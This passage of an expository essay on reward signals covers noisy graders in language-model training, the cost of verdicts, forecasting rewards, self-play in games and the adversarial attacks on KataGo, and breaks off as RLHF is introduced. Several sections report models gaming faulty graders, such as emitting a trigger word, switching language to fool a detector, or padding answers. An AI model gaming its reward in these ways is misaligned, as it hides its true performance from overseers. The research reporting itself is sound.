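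Both adjustments improved on uncorrected training across the mathematics models tested, including the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math. Gupta and Joshi report that the second method scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction, when false rejections depended on an answer's format. With real graders, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. In another study, Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with the model's own mistakes, and the same correction failed even with the true error rates. Those errors were tied to particular wrong answers, while the correction treats all wrong answers alike.

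### Experiments with errors a model can learn

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a computer can always solve correctly. They introduced specific faults into the grader and tracked both its verdicts and the models' real accuracy.

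Random errors mostly delayed learning. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with an exact grader. When the grader instead accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving too early and ended at 64.3%. It collapsed to 0.6% when the accepted word was "python".

The difference came from how the model tended to answer when it used each word. When it opened with "Certainly", it usually did the arithmetic properly, but when it wrote "python", it tended to produce some code and then invent the output. Egashira and colleagues measured this association for each trigger by averaging the credit an exact grader would have given to all the initial answers that contained it. Common triggers with a negative average led to collapse, and common ones with a positive average usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average tended to disappear before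 they could do damage.

They also made the grader accept near misses on both sides of the true answer. Within about 50 steps it was accepting almost everything, and learning stalled. When the grader accepted near misses on only one side, it made fewer errors at first, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. This is probably because a one-sided fault teaches a model to aim too high or too low, while a symmetrical one keeps it near the true answer.

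Systematic false negatives did much less harm, even when the grader rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then got better at arithmetic, after a delay. A false negative withholds a reward, but a model can still earn it if it finds another way to express a correct answer.

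These faults were artificial, and a natural one may be less dangerous. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model for 400 steps on 250 Python problems, using either their original tests, about three per problem, or roughly a hundred additional ones. The original tests let some wrong programs through every time, which inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. On new problems, the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 points. About 48% of the supposed false positives were wrong programs, so overly strict extra tests don't fully explain the small difference.

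The share of false positives did not grow during Zhang's runs. Zhang suggests that the model was repeating mistakes it already made, not learning to exploit the tests. In the most common category, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no obvious trick to reuse across problems. A wrong program that passes every test also gets the same reward as a correct one, and in the reweighting example, two kinds of answer with equal acceptance rates keep the same ratio however large *k* becomes. Larger models or longer runs might still learn to exploit the tests.

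### Rewards that contain no information

If a grader hands out rewards at random, TPR and FPR are equal and the policy should learn nothing. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

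Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to GRPO's cap on updates, which can amplify a habit the model already has, in this case reasoning in the style of computer code. Positive and negative credits cancel on average only while the policy stays close to the version that wrote the answers. Plesner and colleagues show algebraically that the credits no longer cancel exactly once the cap takes effect, so random rewards can still push the policy in some direction. Other researchers calculate that this effect is too small to explain the gains. They point to the strength of the starting model, since they also found gains outside the Qwen family.

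A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains, and most of the benefit of random rewards disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Researchers have not settled which explanation is right, but none of the explanations depends on random rewards teaching a model mathematics.

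This also weakens other evidence that training tolerates bad rewards. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. If a model can improve on a familiar benchmark with almost any reward, we can learn little about the reward from its score there. This is less of a concern for the Python experiments by Plesner and colleagues, because Qwen3 8B did badly when half the groups were reversed.

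### Karpathy's Go player

In *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024), Karpathy imagines training a Go program with a reward model based on human preferences between boards, instead of with the results of games. He argues that this would fail partly because people's impressions of a board are a poor guide to who will win. The more serious problem is that training would soon find boards unlike any in the comparisons that the reward model happens to score very highly. He describes language models answering prompts with "The the the the the the" for the same reason. Developers can add such answers to the reward model's training data, but the language model then finds others, so they have to stop training early.

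If people misjudged Go boards only at random, the experiment might work better than Karpathy expects. Their mistakes would largely average out across many comparisons, and a program could in principle learn from preferences that favoured the winning side only slightly more often than chance. But people share habits of judgement. If most of them overrated a certain kind of position, the reward model would learn to overrate it too, and the program would steer towards it. Experiments by Egashira and colleagues suggest that the program's play would then plateau, as long as such positions were still reasonably good. Positions that only the reward model overrated might be terrible, and steering towards them could make the program's play collapse.

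Real results keep correcting AlphaGo Zero's value network, but they would never correct this reward model. Egashira and colleagues added such corrections to their own runs by using an exact grader at regular intervals. Using it at one step in ten repaired most of the damage in runs that had plateaued. In runs that had collapsed, they needed it at every second step, and the models usually kept producing the trigger anyway, alongside correct reasoning. So a Go program trained on human preferences might do much better if real results decided even a modest share of its games.

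Karpathy still considers training on human preferences useful for language models. People who would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips can often pick the best of several, so their choices contain information that the model lacks. In the table above, a flawed grader is also useful at first. Light optimisation against it raises accuracy from 20% to 90%, and accuracy falls only when training continues for too long.

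## How cheap a verdict has to be

A signal is cheap when one verdict costs little compared with the attempt it grades. But a developer pays for every verdict in the training run, so the total cost also depends on how many the run needs. At ten cents each, a thousand verdicts cost $100 and a billion cost $100 million.

Delay adds up by the batch, because a developer can collect many verdicts at once but has to update the model in sequence. The model writes a batch of answers and is trained on their grades before it writes the next batch. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 training steps. If each batch of grades had taken a day to arrive, the run would have lasted more than 28 years, however many graders worked in parallel. Training on grades for older versions of the model would shorten the wait, but those grades apply to answers that the current model may no longer give.

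### Why self-play needs so many verdicts

The larger AlphaGo Zero run used 29 million finished games, partly because each result carries so little information. A win or loss between two equal players gives one bit of information, which training spreads over a few hundred moves. All 29 million results would fit in less than four megabytes.

AlphaGo Zero also started from random moves, so its search had only the rules and the results of its games to build on. This works in Go because every game has a winner, however badly both sides play, so even the first random games produced usable results.

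A language model that started by choosing at random among 100,000 tokens would produce a particular three-token answer once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Every answer in every group would score zero, so GRPO would have no differences in score to learn from. Training on human text before reinforcement learning solves this problem. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started with 15.6% accuracy on AIME, and at that rate a group of sixteen answers contains at least one right answer about 93% of the time. The verdicts then mostly have to shift the model towards methods it already uses occasionally.

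That run graded about 5.3 million answers, and some useful runs grade fewer than 100,000. The comparison makes language models look a little more efficient than they are, because the shorter runs also achieve less. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human player through its games, while many of the shorter runs only raise a small model's score on one benchmark.

### The price of 29 million verdicts

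If the rules of Go did not settle who had won, DeepMind would have had to pay a grader for each result. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) gives prices for grading answers to medical questions with a language model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $133.20 per 1,000 answers, with an average of 11.6 calls per answer, one for each criterion in the rubric. Google's Gemma 4 26B, whose weights anyone can download, cost $0.45 per 1,000 answers and graded up to three criteria per call.

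The table applies those prices to AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games and to a run of 96,000 graded answers, the size Plesner and colleagues used for medical questions.

| Grader | 96,000 verdicts | 29 million verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| A person, at one minute each | 1,600 hours | about 483,000 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $12,800 | about $3.9 million |
| Gemma 4 26B | about $43 | about $13,000 |

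At one minute each, 29 million human verdicts would take roughly 240 working years, and most tasks worth automating take longer than a minute to judge. A large company could afford the Claude bill, and a university group could afford the Gemma bill. Longer answers would cost more to grade, and the Gemma figure is based on a list price because the provider didn't report what it charged. Even if that figure is ten times too low, price alone no longer prevents developers from grading tens of millions of short answers, though they still have to worry about the quality of the verdicts.

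Claude processed about 3.9 times as many tokens as Gemma but cost about 296 times as much, so most of the gap comes from the price of each token. A developer can also run Gemma on its own hardware. On one H100, a common data-centre chip, grading an answer takes about half a second, and grading all 96,000 would take about 14 hours.

### Training against cheap graders

Plesner and colleagues also tested whether cheap graders produce worse models. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and the largest of the three on legal and financial tasks from PRBench. Both benchmarks include a rubric for each task. They screened 52 language models as graders and chose twelve to supply rewards. Three expensive reference judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the trained models on separate tasks.

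Training the 8-billion-parameter model against Gemma 4 26B gave scores that averaged 1 point out of 100 below those from the best grader in each setting, and captured 95% of the improvement possible with the best grader. The researchers also tried picking the cheapest grader that had at least 80% agreement with a reference judge. That grader, usually OpenAI's small open model GPT oss 20B, came within 2.7 points of the best on average and captured 82% of the improvement. The two choices cost 98.8% and 99.7% less than grading with the reference judges.

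A grader's agreement with the reference judges only roughly predicted how well it would train a model. On the mixed set of hard and easier HealthBench tasks, GPT oss 20B matched the references on 84% of criteria and Grok 4.20 on 78%. Yet the 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.33 before training, reached 0.37 when trained against GPT oss 20B and 0.46 when trained against Grok. One possible reason is that GRPO depends on how a grader ranks several answers to the same question, which agreement on single criteria does not measure.

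The averages hide some larger losses. On that mixed set, the cheapest-acceptable rule fell 6.2 points short of the best grader and captured only 46% of the available improvement. A few runs failed outright:

- When Qwen3 8B served as the grader, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on hard HealthBench tasks fell from 0.16 to 0.08. This grader agreed with the references on 77% of criteria, more than some graders that worked well, and the researchers could not explain the failure.
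- LFM2 24B agreed with the references on only about half the criteria. The smallest model trained against it ended up writing answers about one token long.

The PRBench runs had a different problem. The average answer grew from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the 5,000-token limit, and by the end the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of answers. The extra text may have been useful detail or padding that the graders rewarded. Rubric graders are vulnerable to reward hacking, but the researchers did not run a dedicated test for it.

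The reference judges are language models too. They were unanimous on 81.5% of the criteria in one sample, and two human experts who checked 50 of Claude's verdicts found no errors. This suggests that obvious mistakes are rare, but all the graders may share a bias toward, say, confident and thorough-sounding answers. Training would then raise the reference scores without improving the medical advice. The experiments also lacked controlled repeats, and no run used a reference judge as its training grader, so they can't show what the most expensive verdicts would have achieved. All four authors list the company Handshake AI as an affiliation, and one also lists ETH Zurich.

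The evidence suggests only that, in short runs with small models, paying more for a decent grader usually brought little benefit. A longer run would give the model more time to find any consistent errors in the cheap grader.

### Forecasts that events settle

Some signals are nearly exact but slow. An election result settles a forecast about the election, but perhaps months after a model makes it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, consider this too slow for training. Like most other researchers, they use events that have already happened. A language model's training text doesn't cover events after its end date, so researchers can have the model forecast later events whose outcomes they already know.

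The reward usually comes from the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.30.

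In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 past events, with four forecasts for each. The reward was a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247, barely better than always answering 50%, to 0.179. Qwen3-235B, which is seven times as large but did not receive this training, scored 0.211.

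An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), also found gains, using 10,000 real questions and 90,000 synthetic ones. Its best system, which combined seven training runs, reached a Brier score of 0.190 and made a profit of $52 in simulated betting. The forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions and described the results in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models. Without background research in its prompt, the model gained only 3 points.

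Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let the model search for evidence itself during training. They graded 16,896 forecasts on about 2,100 questions from the betting site Polymarket. Their small model finished with a Brier score of 0.254, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256, but always answering 50% would have scored better than both. The researchers had excluded questions that bettors considered nearly settled, and they hid the betting odds, which would have scored 0.189, from the models. The model improved more clearly in calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, and in the share of questions it answered, which rose from 79% to nearly 100%.

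These runs need few outcomes because one event's outcome can be used to score any number of forecasts. A Go result applies only to the game that produced it, but an election result can be used to score eight forecasts from this week's model and eight more from next week's. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this by having a model forecast the same event on several dates, using only the news available on each date, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. Its version of the Brier score adds up the errors for every possible outcome, so the values are higher than when only one outcome is counted. With training, the score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.668 when the model trained on one date per event. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

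Waiting for real outcomes limits how often a model can be updated and how many outcomes it can learn from. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three small models 500 questions a day about events due the next day, collected the outcomes in the evening and then updated the models, which they could do only once a day. They discarded any question whose outcome was not available on schedule, which was 35.65% of questions over five days of observation. At that rate, eight days of training would yield about 2,600 usable outcomes. Forecasts still improved over the eight days, so even a few slow updates can help a model that starts with some ability.

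### Exact outcomes, imperfect rewards

Even when an event's outcome is known for certain, it can be poor evidence about the reasoning behind a forecast. A well-judged forecast of 70% looks wrong three times in ten. Chandak and colleagues point out that on yes-or-no questions, bad reasoning also often reaches the right answer and earns a reward. They therefore used about 248,000 news articles to generate about 52,000 questions with short answers, such as the name of a new prime minister.

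Automation brings back some of the errors that real outcomes were supposed to avoid. Turtel and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to determine what had happened from later news. Its verdicts are much more reliable than a judge's opinion of the forecast because it had evidence the forecasting model lacked, but it can still misread an article. Questions written after the event can also give away the answer. When Chandak and colleagues left such hints in their training questions, the model became worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to rely on them.

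The training method can also distort a score that rewards honest forecasts. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and a model's forecasts cluster around 70%. GRPO reinforces the higher forecasts in the group when the event happens and the lower ones when it doesn't. With the Brier score, the upward push is proportional to 0.3 and occurs 70% of the time, while the downward push is proportional to 0.7 and occurs 30% of the time. The two pushes balance, so the forecasts stay near 70%.

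Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the two pushes equally strong. The upward one still occurs more often, so the forecasts climb towards 100%. Ye and colleagues prove a general version of this result for questions with several possible outcomes. In their experiments, the division made the models overconfident and worsened their probability scores, while the share of correct top choices hardly changed. Long training on outcomes may distort forecasts even without the division. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that they can drift towards 0% or 100% after enough passes through the data, and suggests stopping early.

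### Rewards taken from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) want to extend this kind of reward far beyond forecasting. They argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. If an expert rates a health assistant's advice before anyone follows it, the assistant can't earn credit for a good strategy that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton call rating advice in advance "human prejudgement" and expect it to limit what a system can discover.

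Their alternative is a grounded reward, which comes from what happens after the system acts. A tutoring system could learn from exam results, and a system that designs materials could learn from measurements of strength. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who eats a cake and says whether it was tasty is reporting a consequence that an expert reading the recipe could only predict.

No single measurement captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that combines several. For a user who asks to become fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the mixture would gradually change according to the user's satisfaction. The resulting reward would still be a proxy for fitness, since a drug that slows the heart improves resting heart rate without making anyone fitter. The user could correct the reward by complaining, but might take weeks to notice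 the problem.

The achievements Silver and Sutton cite as evidence mostly had exact verdicts that took little effort to obtain. Besides games, their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Their health, education and laboratory examples are proposals. They acknowledge that earlier game-playing systems did not extend to open-ended problems with ill-defined rewards.

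In laboratory work, each new design needs its own experiment, so it lacks the advantage that makes forecasting affordable. Suppose testing a new material costs $100 and takes a day. A training run that needed 96,000 verdicts would cost $9.6 million in tests. If the run had 100 steps, it would take at least 100 days, even if all 960 tests in each step ran at once.

Commercial results can be faster, but they are often noisy. An online shop knows within minutes whether a visitor bought something, but one purchase is weak evidence about the page's design. To reliably tell a page that sells to 2.0% of visitors from one that sells to 2.1%, the shop would need to show each version to about 320,000 people. Even then, sales are an exact signal only if the shop's target is sales. If it wants satisfied customers, a misleading page may score well until customers start returning their purchases.

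Silver and Sutton suggest that a system could plan with a world model, a learned simulation that predicts the consequences of the system's actions. This could greatly reduce the number of real experiments. But planning would favour actions whose results the simulation predicts to be better than they are, and correcting those errors would take more real experiments.

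## Whether self-play needed such a signal, tested on other games

AlphaZero had cheap, exact results in all three of its games, so its success alone can't show whether it needed them. The argument that it did has three premises:

1. A program that starts from random play has no outside information about which moves are good, apart from the results of its games.
2. Each round of training uses games that the previous round's policy played. If a policy can learn to cause an error in its results, the error will become more common with every round.
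3. Learning from scratch takes millions of results.

If all three are true, self-play from scratch needs results that take very little compute to produce and contain no errors a policy can exploit. This requirement is slightly weaker than exactness, since AlphaGo Zero worked despite a small share of wrongly resigned games. The argument does not establish whether such results are enough.

### Four programs that changed the method

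Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, which he developed at IBM in the early 1990s, fits the premises well. Its neural network began with random weights and played both sides. It learned much as the noughts-and-crosses program did, with a network in place of the table. An early version that received only the raw board became about as strong as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert moves. Later versions also received features Tesauro designed by hand. The strongest of these trained on about 1.5 million games and lost a 40-game series to former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Backgammon suits this method because the dice keep producing new positions, even when both players are poor.

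OpenAI Five had a harder problem because it played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decisions for each player, so the result is very weak evidence about whether any one decision was good. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain that they wanted to maximise the chance of beating professionals, but also rewarded events such as collecting resources and penalised others, such as a character's death. They describe these extra signals as important for successful training. The program used no human replays, but it still relied on human knowledge, because team members chose the signals based on what they knew about the game.

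OpenAI also tried rewarding only wins and losses in a simpler, one-on-one version of the game. Training was about ten times slower, and the program reached semi-professional level but remained weaker than OpenAI's best bot for that version. In this smaller game, the program could learn to play well without intermediate rewards, but using them saved a lot of computation.

OpenAI Five earned rewards for collecting resources, an imperfect proxy for winning, but two features of the reward discouraged it from hoarding gold and ignoring its base. The developers subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's own, so two copies could not both profit by collecting gold without fighting. They also kept winning as part of the reward. In April 2019 the program beat the world champions, OG, 2–0, with a pool of 17 characters instead of the usual 117. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the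 public, although human players abandoned more than two fifths of the games it won.

DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) learned to play StarCraft II, a war game with an enormous number of possible actions at each moment. It began by imitating human replays instead of starting from scratch. Its developers then trained it in a league of many agents, including some, called exploiters, that were trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. The agents still learned from who won each game, but human play had supplied much of the information about what to try.

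MuZero, which DeepMind described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learned from scratch through self-play, as AlphaZero did, but searched differently. It looked ahead using a learned model that predicts what matters about future positions, while AlphaZero uses the rules of the game. MuZero relied on this model even when its search ran past the end of the game. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go.

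This helps narrow down where exactness matters. AlphaZero dropped the matches between networks, and MuZero also dropped the true scores inside the search, but both still trained on the real results of finished games. So did TD-Gammon, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. These examples don't show how the systems would have performed with faulty results, so the evidence that they needed accurate ones is only indirect.

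### An exact score among human partners

In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, there is always a strategy that does not lose on average to any opponent, as long as the players alternate who goes first. A program that finds this strategy by playing itself will not lose on average to people either, even if it has never seen a human game. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) explains that self-play has no such guarantee in games that involve cooperation, even with unlimited computing power.

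Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each scores 1 if they pass safely. Copies of one program might all learn to keep left and score perfectly. The same program would crash in a country where people drive on the right. Its training scores were exact, but they didn't show which side human drivers would choose.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and depend on temporary alliances. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned, without human data, a version in which players cannot talk. It became superhuman at a two-player variant. In the full game, its style of play was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games. When the researchers instead started from a network trained on human play, self-play gradually moved the program away from strategies that worked with human-like players. Stopping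 training early helped, and so did letting a fixed network trained on human games propose the moves.

The 2022 paper turned this into a method by penalising the program for moving too far from a model of human play, much like the KL penalty used in training language models. In a 200-game tournament with people, both versions of the resulting program, Diplodocus, had a higher average score than any other participant who played more than two games.

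Meta's Cicero (2022) played the full game, in which players negotiate by text. Its language model learned from messages between human players, since training only with its own copies would not have taught it to negotiate in English. Its planning combined the game's score with a penalty for departing from human-like play. Across 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average.

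Self-play doesn't always produce a bad partner. OpenAI (2019) reported that OpenAI Five had a rudimentary ability to play alongside human teammates, although it had trained only with copies of itself and nothing in its reward ensured that it could play with humans.

### How a program can keep winning without improving

A program can also fail to improve when it has no partners and every result is exact. In rock-paper-scissors, if each new version of a program trains only to beat the last one, it may switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the program is no better than when it started. A set of strategies that beat one another in a circle is called a cycle.

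In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggest why many popular games mostly escape this problem. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, with the strongest at the top and the weakest at the bottom. The wide middle holds many mediocre strategies that beat one another in cycles. The shape narrows higher up because strong play leaves less room for different styles to counter one another. A program that reaches the narrow part can keep improving by playing only a few kinds of opponent.

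Games like Go provably have a wide middle. Suppose each player has a code number and spends the opening moves communicating it through where they place stones. Both players then look up the two numbers in a shared table, and whichever player it lists as the loser resigns. The table can be filled in to produce any pattern of wins, including a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. These strategies belong in the middle and not near the top because nobody would play Go this way.

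The narrow upper part is a hypothesis, which Czarnecki and colleagues tested by sampling roughly 1,000 search programs for each of several games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board. They then simulated a simple learner that kept a population of these programs and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but those above a certain size nearly always reached the strongest programs.

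Several of the developers' choices fit this picture. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players, which let it start self-play at a higher level of skill, and its exploiters gave it more varied opponents. OpenAI Five played 20% of its training games against older versions of itself, which made it harder to forget how to beat them. AlphaGo Zero's search may have had an effect similar to starting from human play, since search makes even a weak network play better.

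### The attacks on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained weak Go programs that consistently beat KataGo, a superhuman one. Weak players should not be able to do this if the upper part of the top is almost free of cycles. The training method was similar to AlphaZero's, except that the new program, the adversary, always played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network but could not see the weights.

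Wang and colleagues' first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. It left doomed stones inside KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass before capturing them, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under Tromp–Taylor scoring. The researchers blocked this attack by preventing KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result.

They then trained a second adversary against the protected version. This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. At 10 million simulations, which would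 take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary beats KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs in the world, but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Wang and colleagues regard this cycle as evidence against the claim that strong play is mostly free of cycles. Sampling ordinary search programs would probably not reveal the cycle, because the adversary's strategy works only against opponents with one particular weakness.

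People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would normally be almost certain to win. Other players have since beaten several more Go programs the same way.

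KataGo's developers changed its self-play training so that a small share of games started from positions with rings. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training the adversary won 47% of games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 simulations. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later networks and two other defences. One of the figures below comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same work.

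| Defended program | Simulations per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

In each of the nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version rarely lost to any of the old attacks, but training a new variant of the attack took only 26% as much computation as the defence had used. To a human, all the ring attacks look much alike and are about equally easy to stop.

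The program in the last row used a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's can. Its failure suggests that KataGo's type of network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program has little incentive to explore unusual positions when its opponent plays the same way.

The attackers' success also shows that the win signal did not cause the weakness. The attackers learned from the same exact scores as KataGo, but from games in which the weakness affected the result. In ordinary self-play, neither copy of KataGo had learned how to attack a ring, so building one rarely led to a loss.

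### Small games with known solutions

Nobody knows the best move in most Go positions, so it is usually impossible to say how far a Go program is from perfect play. In some smaller games, a computer can work out the best move.

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. You can find out who is winning by writing the size of each heap in binary, one below the other, and counting the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number, the player to move will lose against perfect play. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the units column has five 1s and the eights column has one. Taking the whole heap of 9 makes every column even, so it is a winning move.

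In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. With five heaps, its value network classified positions as won or lost with 90% accuracy. Accuracy fell to a little over 60% with six heaps and close to 50% with seven, no better than guessing. From the seven-heap starting position, the program did not find any of the three winning moves in more than four million simulations.

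Zhou and Riis blame the network's difficulty in learning whether a count is odd or even. Seeing half the board in Go usually gives some idea of who is ahead, but seeing all but one heap in Nim may give no idea at all, because the hidden heap can change who is winning. A network that has learned only part of the pattern therefore gets little benefit from it and can't reliably guide the search.

They tested this diagnosis in two ways. First, they replaced the network with a lookup table on the five-heap game, and the table chose the right move about twice as often. Second, they gave each player separate heaps, so that the best plan was to take one counter at a time. The original network learned this version within ten rounds of 100 games each, which also shows that self-play from scratch does not always need millions of results.

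Both tests support the diagnosis, but neither is conclusive. The lookup table was no better than the network at judging who was winning, and Zhou and Riis did not try it on seven heaps, where the failure was worst. The game with separate heaps is also much easier than Nim for reasons unrelated to odd and even numbers. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a web page on Riis's later work, describes a more direct remedy, which is to give the network the previous position as well as the current one. The network can then learn how to respond to the change, while a network given only the current position stays near chance.

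In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) ran similar tests on Connect Four and Chomp. They compared the moves in 60 self-play games per setting with those of a perfect solver. In Connect Four, AlphaZero chose a best move 78.5% of the time, but all 60 games contained at least one mistake, and the first usually came within the first few moves. The solver ranks quick wins above slow ones, so some of these mistakes may only have delayed a win, but others turned winning positions into draws or losses.

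Chomp is played on a rectangular grid of squares. A player chooses a square and removes it together with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. On square boards, the first player can win by leaving only the top row and left column, then answering each move in one with the matching move in the other. AlphaZero played perfectly in the games that Kong and colleagues examined on 9×9 and 10×10 boards. On a 9×10 board, where this strategy doesn't work, it made the right move in 61% of the positions that had one, and on a 10×11 board in 47%. Every game on these two boards began with a mistake.

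Kong and colleagues then added the solver's best moves to the training targets. On the 10×11 board, the program played all 60 games without a mistake, so the network could evidently learn those moves, but the usual training had failed to teach them. The program was less reliable from random starting positions, choosing correctly in 29 of 35 cases. Showing the ordinary program its recent positions, which had worked for Nim, did not help at Chomp.

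One possible reason for the failures is that, as in Go, an exact result can mislabel an earlier position. In Connect Four, the player to move was losing in 814 of the recorded positions but won from 117 of them after the opponent made a mistake, so training labels those 117 as wins. Such errors may not average out if both copies of the program keep missing the same reply. They can't be the whole explanation, because the program that trained with the solver's help played Connect Four better even though a slightly larger share of its losing positions were labelled as wins.

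### What survives of the argument

The case for an exact signal is strongest for programs that start from random play and learn only from results. TD-Gammon's first version and AlphaZero could learn this way because every finished game, however badly played, gave them accurate information about winning. Human replays and hand-made rewards reduce how much a program must learn from results, but AlphaStar and OpenAI Five still used the true result to go beyond what their developers had supplied.

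An exact signal does not guarantee perfect or robust play, because it only measures who won the games that took place. It cannot correct a weakness that never makes the program lose to a copy of itself. Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which wins from the usual starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any legal position. Self-play rewards a program for becoming a champion against its own copies. KataGo shows that such a program can be far from an expert even when no human could beat it by playing ordinary Go.

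## Human ratings and the reward models trained on them

Most people can say which of two drafts of a condolence letter they prefer, though no program can calculate whether either is well written. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns such choices into a reward. OpenAI used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and it became a standard stage in training chatbots. Since people can't grade millions of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices and scores the answers during training.

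### From comparisons to scores

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model on many such choices. It is usually a language model with a new final layer, so that it outputs a single score instead of text.
3. They train the policy by reinforcement learning to write answers that score higher, usually with a KL penalty.

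A rater's choice doesn't come with a score, so the second step needs a rule that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

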